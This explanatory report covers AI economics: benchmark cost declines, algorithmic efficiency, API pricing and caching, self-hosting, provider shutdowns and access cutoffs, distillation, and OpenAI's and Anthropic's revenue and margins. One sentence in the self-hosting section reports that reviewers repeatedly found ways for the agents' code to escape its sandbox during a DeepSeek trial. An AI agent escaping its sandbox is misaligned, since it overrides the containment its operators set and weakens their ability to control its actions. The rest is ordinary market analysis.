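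Epoch AI's newer work also counts tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), which summarizes the study, puts the fall at 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

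In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

Costs fell much faster than average in that example, partly because the 75 percent score was still expensive when the comparison began. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level falls by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) when the level is first reached, and by 32 percent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, a typical level gets somewhat more than 100 times cheaper in its first 18 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

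Starting prices can be very high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu | A token at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
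| Epoch AI | The cheapest token at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest answer at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's earlier ones. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and leave out the market's first year, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

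Their results also depend heavily on the score they hold fixed. Among models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest range. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that old levels of performance get cheaper more slowly than new ones. An average over many levels therefore depends on how many new levels the researchers include.

The same effect probably explains part of Zhu's low figure. Zhu's main index averages prices across the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest option, but Zhu also found slow declines when tracking only the cheapest model above a fixed capability level. The token price fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold for those above the 75th percentile. Many models had passed the median level long before 2025, so most of its fall in price may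 already have happened.

Roodman and Bye's rates are the most useful for estimating what last year's best performance will cost next year, as long as the work resembles a benchmark. Buyers budgeting for a routine job that cheap models already do well should expect prices to fall much more slowly.

### What a completed task costs

Nobody has shown how fast the price of completed work is falling. Zhu tried to measure it by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model needs to finish a fixed set of tests. Depending on the time window and method version, the estimated cost at equal capability rose 36 percent a year, rose 120 percent a year or fell 38 percent a year. The intervals around all three estimates include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task decline reported in an earlier version of the paper.

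The problem is that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Zhu's data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI study, too few to test that study's 13-fold figure.

Even a good series of this kind would show only the cost of completing a test. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work also needs retries, software around the model and a person to approve the result. If a job costs $10 in tokens and $40 in a reviewer's time, a 13-fold fall in the token cost lowers the total from $50 to about $41.

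### Algorithmic efficiency

Cheaper chips can explain only part of falls this large, since chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49 percent a year. Most of the rest comes from needing less computation for the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a developer needed 10^25 FLOP for some level last year and needs 2.5 × 10^24 now, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

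Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate at about threefold a year for language models in general. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, estimated it at about sixfold a year, with a very wide interval.

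The interval is wide partly because such an estimate has to convert capability points into compute, and the conversion rate is uncertain. Suppose better algorithms add 7 ECI points a year to a model trained with constant compute. If ten times the compute also adds 7 points, as in the least favourable of the Llama families, a year of better algorithms is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If it adds 11 points, the equivalent increase is 4.3-fold, and if it adds 15, it is 2.9-fold.

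Gundlach and colleagues found in separate work that the gains also depend on scale, so there may be no single rate. If a new method saves 30 percent of the compute in a small run and 90 percent in a large one, the estimate depends on the run size researchers choose. A figure from GPT-2-sized models could then be far too low for the frontier, and a figure from the frontier could be too high for a company that can afford only small runs.

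### Do chips and algorithms explain the fall in price?

Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms that improve 3- to 6-fold a year together cut the price of a fixed level of capability 4.5- to 9-fold a year. This is close to the 5- to 10-fold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

The agreement is partly luck, because estimates of algorithmic efficiency concern training, while buyers pay for inference. A model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so a developer who needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same capability can use a model half the size, which costs half as much to run. Training algorithms that improve 3- to 6-fold a year would therefore make inference only 1.7- to 2.4-fold cheaper. Better chips bring the total to 2.6- to 3.7-fold, and something else must explain the rest of the fall in price. Candidates include faster inference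 software, shorter reasoning, small models trained on the output of large ones, and lower profit margins.

Gundlach and colleagues separated some of these causes by looking at open-weight models. Any provider can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of compute. They divided the annual fall in these models' prices by 1.43, the factor by which hardware improved each year, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

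| Annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Remainder after hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All models divided by open-weight | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the last row as the effect of shrinking margins at companies with closed models. This interpretation is rough because the two benchmarks disagree and the intervals around the underlying estimates overlap. The threefold gain from algorithms is more consistent, but it is a residual, so it includes every cause they did not measure. Multiplying it by the hardware gain will always give the figure they started from.

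Investors' money is one such cause. A company that uses it to sell below cost and win customers lowers the measured price without any technical progress, and the price can rise again when the money runs out. Chip rents can also rise. A provider that signed a new H100 contract in March 2026 paid more per hour than it would have in autumn 2025, so its hardware factor was below one. Rents rose during the same months that Zhu's index stopped falling, although seven months of noisy data can't establish a connection.

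### Open-weight models and latecomers

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months to a year, according to earlier Epoch AI estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that open-weight models bring frontier performance to consumer hardware within a year. In November 2025, open-weight models gave most of the best GPQA Diamond scores for the money at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores overall.

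Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat because the leading companies also keep lowering their prices for any given level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, supports that view. But a company can match its competitors' low prices and still earn little. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* doubts that large profits are possible when an advantage lasts so briefly. At Roodman and Bye's initial rate, an answer that costs a dollar when a level of performance is first reached costs 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. To keep its revenue from that level constant, the seller would need more than eight times as many sales after six months.

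A latecomer can train an equivalent model for much less than the pioneer spent. For training, the gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms can simply be multiplied, so the cost falls 4.5- to 9-fold a year. A run that cost $800 million would cost $90 million to $180 million a year later and $10 million to $40 million after two years. A company with a tenth of the pioneer's budget could match the run after 1 to 1.5 years, slightly longer than the open-weight lag. This assumes that the latecomer learns the new methods, can use them at its own scale and buys chips at falling prices. If chips got no cheaper, the run would cost $130 million to $270 million after a year.

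A latecomer with a fixed budget gets no closer to the frontier, even though imitation is cheap. Better chips multiply the compute it can buy by about 1.5 each year, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Even if the latecomer learns every new algorithm immediately, its share of the leader's compute shrinks by a factor of more than three each year.

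By the same arithmetic, the pioneer's trained model loses 78 to 89 percent of its replacement value in a year. The chips that trained it can hold their value far better. While H100 rents were rising in 2026, owners could earn more from their old chips even as the models trained on them became cheap to reproduce. The pioneer also keeps what it learned from its experiments, which can lower the cost of its next model even after competitors have matched the last one.

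## What does renting a model buy, and what does it leave out?

A customer who rents a model through an API owns nothing that can lose its value. Anthropic sells credit from $5, and the customer can switch to a better or cheaper model whenever one appears. But the provider keeps the model and decides who may use it, for what and for how long.

### How providers charge

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens as of December 2026.

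An agent sends the whole conversation so far with every request, so the customer pays for the same text many times. Caching reduces that cost because the provider keeps the processed text in memory and the model doesn't have to process it again. With Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs a twentieth of the normal price. Customers can also get half off by submitting requests in batches and waiting for the results, or pay double for up to 2.5 times the speed.

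Prices per token are hard to compare across models because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's newer models produce about 30 percent more tokens from the same text than its older ones, so a newer model that costs 20 percent less per token than an older one costs slightly more per page.

Anthropic also sorts customers into usage tiers with different rate limits, which cap how many requests they can make. Up to the limit, the list price per token stays the same regardless of volume, whereas buying up scarce chips raises their price. Very large customers may negotiate a discount. Customers who reach their limit can't buy more until they move up a tier or reach an agreement with the sales team.

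### The cost of one agent task

Suppose an agent fixes a software bug by reading 2 million input tokens and writing 100,000 output tokens. With Opus 5.5 this costs $8 for input and $2 for output, or $10 in total. If 1.8 million of the input tokens are old text that the agent reads from the cache, and it stores the other 200,000 there, the cost is

1.8 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $5 + 0.1 × $20 = $3.36.

Cached text would then make up 86 percent of the task's tokens. That is close to the share for agents on OpenRouter, which is more than 85 percent according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

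The table below compares this with other options. The price for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol comes from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The off-peak price for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*.

| Model and options | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20.00 |
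| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cached | $3.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cached and in batches | $1.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.25–1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cached | $0.10 |

Haiku's price depends on whether a request has more than 100,000 input tokens. The batch discount is of limited use to agents because each step usually has to wait for the result of the previous one.

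The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and succeeds. Suppose instead that Opus succeeds 90 percent of the time and DeepSeek 60 percent, and that a person spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt. A working repair then costs about $15 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's tokens are 35 times cheaper.

Many customers decide that the cheaper model is good enough. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with over two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. In June 2026 it announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 at about a tenth of the cost, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Customers don't need their own chips to use open-weight models like DeepSeek V4, since companies such as Featherless also host these models and rent them out.

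### When is it cheaper to run a model yourself?

A call-centre consultancy tried to replace Opus 5.5 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a rented server with four H200s, successors to the H100. Over 27 days in September, the consultancy's agents had read 388.5 billion tokens, 96 percent of them from the cache, and written 0.4 billion. From the bills and prices that Tom's Hardware gives, the same mix of tokens costs:

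| Route | Cost per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 at list price | $360 |
| Opus 5.5 by subscription | $14 |
| DeepSeek's own API | $9–18 |
| Rented server, on demand, fully busy | $22 |
| Rented server, on demand, half busy | $44 |

The server costs $441 a day whether or not anyone uses it. It becomes cheaper than Opus at list price at about 1.2 billion tokens a day, which is 6 percent of its capacity. At the on-demand rate, it never becomes cheaper than DeepSeek's API. At the spot price, which was half the on-demand rate, a fully busy server would have cost about as much as the API. But a provider can take back a spot server at any time, and the provider took this one back within minutes of the last test.

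The consultancy paid about $5,500 for subscriptions, while the same tokens would have cost about $140,000 at list price, so list prices are a poor guide to what heavy subscribers pay. The consultancy went back to Opus 5.5, which cost it less than the server would have at the on-demand rate. DeepSeek never wrote code in the test because reviewers kept finding ways for agents' code to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The comparison therefore covers the cost of DeepSeek's tokens but not how well it would have done the work.

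DeepSeek can charge so little because it serves many customers at once and keeps its chips busy. It estimated that its servers cost $87,072 for one day in early 2025, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Charging its R1 model's full price for every token would have brought in $562,027, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*. Actual revenue was far lower because much of the use was free or discounted. At night, DeepSeek moved idle servers to research, which a company with a single rented server usually can't do.

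Better software can make self-hosting much cheaper. The Russian company Nodul got DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to run on two H200s instead of the usual eight by keeping the most-used parts of the model in the chips' memory and the rest in the server's. With 20 agents working at once, further tuning on the same hardware raised each agent's speed from 5.4 to 36.4 tokens per second. The figures are Nodul's own, reported in CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026). Nodul recommends the setup to teams whose security departments forbid sending code to an outside API.

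Confidentiality was also why one lawyer built a server from used Nvidia V100s, chips from 2018, to handle case files. The latest version, described in Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s*, could do the example task in about ten minutes at its top measured speeds, using 3 cents' worth of electricity at data-centre prices. It would pay for itself after about 2,800 tasks compared with Opus 5.5 with caching, or less than three weeks of continuous work, but compared with DeepSeek's API it would need about 140,000 tasks, or more than two and a half years. Copying the design would now cost more, because the price of a used card has risen from roughly $400 to $900, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs*.

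At data-centre scale, owning chips looks cheaper than renting them. In Epoch AI's cost model, owning costs about $2.00 per chip-hour, compared with $9.50 for renting on a contract of three to six months. A company that needs the chips for more than about eleven weeks a year therefore pays less by owning them, provided the need lasts for the life of the chips.

### Limits and outages

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that in spring 2026, Anthropic did not have enough servers to meet demand, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, so subscribers could get less for the same fee. OpenAI responded by announcing it would double its own limits.

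Such shortages can happen because AI companies have to order compute before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and has indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a time than take that risk. Customers also compete with the provider's own research for chips, although Anthropic reportedly schedules training outside peak hours.

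### How many agents could the chips run?

Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at the same time on frontier models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the method:

agents = number of GB300-equivalent chips × agents that each chip can serve.

The chip count comes from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, on the assumption that memory limits production. An agent is one model session that runs without a break. Because each agent runs all 168 hours of the week, the estimated range of agents corresponds to the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

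The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes all the chips run agents. If only a fifth of them do, and the rest train models or serve other purposes, the range falls to 7–34 million. Delays in building data centres would lower it further. The choice of model matters more. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, all the chips together could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models.

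The number of agents a chip can run is hard to calculate because it depends on memory as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew much faster than their 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. The calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On that workload, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. But when Epoch AI checked the calculation by running Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

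Demand could also fall short of supply. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute, sold at current API prices, would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach a run rate of only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would probably have to fall for customers to use that much compute.

### What the renter does not get

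The renter never receives the model's weights (its trained parameters), so they cannot keep using a model after the provider withdraws it. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models in its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin. OpenAI gave six months' notice. Customers who fine-tuned one of these models (trained it further on their own data) will lose their version the same day.

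The replacement can cost more. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra, which would raise the price of the example task from $0.70 to $2.50 before caching. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna would do it for $0.25, if it is good enough. Either way, the customer has to test the new model and change any software that relied on how the old one behaved. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the same version for as long as they have suitable hardware.

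A provider can also end access for reasons unrelated to price. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding-tool company Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts with it. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also withheld future models, including Astra, from Cursor during the notice period.

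The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement giving the product, now called Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how the models and their outputs can be used, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Cursor would have lost less than many customers, since it estimated that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 percent of its user traffic. A product built around a single provider's model would have had eleven weeks to replace it.

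### Distillation

A renter can keep some of a model's ability by distilling it into another model. The renter sends the rented "teacher" a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to predict them. The student can be an open-weight model that the renter has downloaded.

A teacher model's outputs cost far less than training the teacher, since a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly took from Claude had 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, all of them would cost about $360,000 at Opus 5.5's list price. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on one pass through that text would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $12,000 of rented H100 time.

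The student is still not a copy of the teacher. It learns only from behaviour that the prompts bring out, and a small student may be unable to reproduce what a much larger teacher does. The answers also contain less information than the weights. If the teacher gives one next word a probability of 70 percent and another 30 percent, an ordinary answer contains only the word it picked, whereas someone with the weights can train the student on both probabilities. Providers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be useful training material.

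OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. They can close the accounts of customers who appear to do so, but they cannot take back outputs they have already delivered. Even a model successfully trained on those outputs starts to fall behind when the provider releases its next model. Its owner then has to train it on the new model's outputs or find another way to improve it.

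## How much money does capability earn for the companies that sell it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. They make up most of the frontier model market. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as the two combined, according to Epoch AI.

### The revenue series

The two companies' run rates come from You and Bye, who compiled them from company statements and press reports. The table adds later figures for both companies. Anthropic's come from its stock-market listing filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

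| Date | Company | Annual rate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Both | $2.1 billion | Company statements and press |
| Start of 2025 | Both | $6.5 billion | Company statements and press |
| Start of 2026 | Both | $30 billion | Company statements and press |
| August 2026 | Both | $105 billion | Company statements and press |
| Third quarter of 2026 (× 4) | Anthropic | $68 billion | Regulatory filing, unaudited |
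| Third quarter of 2026 (× 4) | OpenAI | $40 billion | Press, one unnamed source |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion | Press, unnamed sources |

The quarterly figures support the August estimate, since four times the two companies' revenue for July to September is $108 billion.

You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140 percent in the second quarter and by 47 percent in the third, which is still a pace of 4.7-fold a year. OpenAI grew almost 50 percent in the third quarter, but its run rate hardly changed in October and November and ended up nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook.

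Forecasts of these figures have a poor record. Epoch AI cites investor reports that Anthropic expected to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate had already risen sevenfold by the end of July. Leaked run rates can also be far off. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), an article on a minor news site, says OpenAI's figure came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting treatment.

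### Why the two companies' figures are not alike

For sales through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. If the customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $35, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and $35 of costs, while OpenAI would book $65 of revenue.

This matters a great deal for Anthropic, because 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Its fees to sales partners were tiny a year earlier and rose by $2.7 billion. Subtracting that increase lowers its half-year revenue from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion. If fees took the same share of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method was about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

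OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, rather than by multiplying a month's revenue by twelve. A busy month therefore raises the figure even though customers have made no commitment for the other eleven. Many of Anthropic's customers can likewise cut their spending at any time, and five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

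### Better models or more customers?

A better model can attract customers, lead them to use it more and let the company charge a higher price. But use also spreads for reasons that have little to do with the latest model. Firms take months to approve new software, and employees copy what works for their colleagues. Because a better model has arrived every few months, adoption has never grown for long without capability also improving, so revenue data alone can't separate the effect of better models from that of spreading adoption.

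Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900 percent in September 2026, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue over twelve months grew about 13-fold. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who already used Claude a year earlier account for roughly 70 percent of revenue and most of its growth. It is unclear whether they spent more because Claude had improved or because more of their staff had started using it.

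You and Bye offer two explanations for the surge in 2026. In the first, coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 that many customers adopted them within a few months, and growth will now slow. ChatGPT followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. In the second, each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. Large projects and then general office work might follow coding, and revenue would keep growing fast as long as models keep improving.

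Coding has been an important source of revenue for Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That is more than a quarter of Anthropic's total run rate at the start of the year, and it excludes revenue from other companies' coding tools that use Claude through the API.

Under the first reading, revenue growth should slow even while capability scores keep rising. Under the second, growth should revive after a strong new model but not after a disappointing one. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, and people familiar with its finances blame much of the later stall on the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to users disliking several of its Opus models and being impressed by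 OpenAI's Astra. These cases suggest that model quality affects revenue within weeks. But customers may just have switched sellers, in which case these shifts would be weak evidence about how fast the whole market grows.

### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has observed that AI revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, this is an elasticity of revenue with respect to capability of about 0.15 (ln 10 / 15). Their elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is 6.5. The product of the two is 1.0, so ten times the training compute would bring ten times the revenue. If ten times the compute adds only 7 to 11 points, as in the Llama families, revenue would grow 3- to 5-fold.

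You and Bye's series gives a somewhat weaker relation. The best ECI score rose about 14 points a year and revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to a gain of about 21 points. At the faster revenue growth of early 2026, it corresponded to about 16.

Neither calculation shows that the points caused the revenue. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to have a fixed relation, and the number of people who have heard of ChatGPT would fit about as well as the ECI. The period is also short and includes only a few independent changes in growth.

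The relation between capability and revenue applies only at the frontier. A score of 150 was the best available when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and customers paid a premium for it. A company that reaches 150 today competes with several others that sell the same level cheaply. MiniMax, which is not far behind the frontier, had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, little more than a third of what it spent on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI.

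### The accounts of GPT-5

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have suggested that each model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this on GPT-5. OpenAI's accounts don't separate its models, so the paper counts all of the company's sales from GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December.

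| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference compute and hosting | $4.3 billion |
| Staff, apart from research | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research | –$0.1 billion |
| R&D in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

The gross margin, which subtracts only inference, is about 30 percent. The operating margin before research is close to zero, with a 90 percent interval from –30 to 10 percent. The table leaves out the $1.2 billion, about a fifth of its revenue, that OpenAI owed Microsoft under a separate agreement.

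GPT-5 earned about $2 billion in gross profit during its four months as OpenAI's main model, compared with $5 billion spent on research. At that rate, it would have had to remain the main model for at least ten months to earn back the research spending. The $5 billion is only illustrative, because it leaves out some earlier research that led to GPT-5 and includes some spending that will benefit GPT-6.

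Sevilla and colleagues originally put the gross margin at 48 percent, which implies inference costs of about $3.2 billion. In March 2026 they raised their estimate of those costs after receiving new information. They also stopped counting compute for free users as a marketing expense and now include it in inference costs. How this compute is counted makes a large difference to the margin. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and roughly $4 billion on inference for free users. With revenue of $13.1 billion, counting only the inference for paying users would give a gross margin of 66 percent.

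OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, offer a rough check on the study's cost estimates. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The study's estimates come to about $31 billion when scaled up to the full year with Microsoft's share added, so they may be slightly low.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and kept 85 percent of its revenue after that cost, up from 12 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That cost excludes free use of Claude, which came to at most $640 million. Including it would still leave a margin of more than 80 percent. Partner fees and marketing bring the margin down to 66 percent.

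After research and other operating costs, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's filing also makes it possible to compare revenue with all the compute the company pays for, including research.

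| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Added revenue per added compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.14 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 | $1.26 |

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in only 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. It orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped in early 2026, revenue rose much faster than the compute bill. By the third quarter it had to rent $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which were far more expensive than its long-term ones, and the return on the additional spending dropped by more than half.

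The last column shows how misleading a single good quarter can be. Another $4.3 billion of compute came with $5.4 billion in revenue growth, whereas extrapolating from the second quarter would have predicted more than $13 billion. The column doesn't show what another dollar of compute would have earned, because much of the new compute went into research that may earn money only through later models.

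### Would the companies make money if compute stopped growing?

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 50 percent. It spends $50 on compute to serve its customers and has $50 left. Suppose also that, to stay competitive, it has to spend as much on research compute this year as it will spend on serving customers next year.

| Serving compute next year | Revenue this year | Serving | Research | Result |
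|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Doubled | $100 | $50 | $100 | –$50 |
| Tripled | $100 | $50 | $150 | –$100 |

A company can break even or lose as much as it earns, depending only on how fast it grows. With a gross margin of m, it breaks even when its serving compute grows by a factor of m/(1 – m) a year. At a 50 percent margin the factor is 1, which means constant compute. At GPT-5's 30 percent it is 0.43, so the company would lose money even if its compute stayed constant. At Anthropic's 85 percent it is 5.7, although salaries and partner fees lower that considerably.

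The argument therefore fails for OpenAI as of late 2025, unless the company could cut research spending to less than half the cost of serving customers. The argument is hardly needed for Anthropic, which came close to breaking even while its compute spending grew about fourfold a year.

The example also assumes that revenue would continue after the stop. A company that stopped alone would soon have an outdated model, and customers would leave. If all companies stopped together, models would stay current for longer and research could shrink. But companies that were behind would catch up, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models, so a 50 percent margin might not last.

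Contracts already signed would also make stopping expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, about one and a half times the company's annual rate of revenue in the third quarter.

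### Why sellers keep only part of the value

The price a seller can charge depends on the alternatives. Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to a customer, and a rival's model does it equally well for $5. The seller can't charge more than $5, and the customer keeps the other $95. If the rival's version is worth only $80 to the customer, the seller can charge up to $25, which is the rival's $5 price plus the $20 difference in value. The price reflects how far the model is ahead of its competitors, and most of the capability they share earns the seller nothing extra.

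Such leads are short. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. OpenAI won back customers in 2026 partly by cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with its Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

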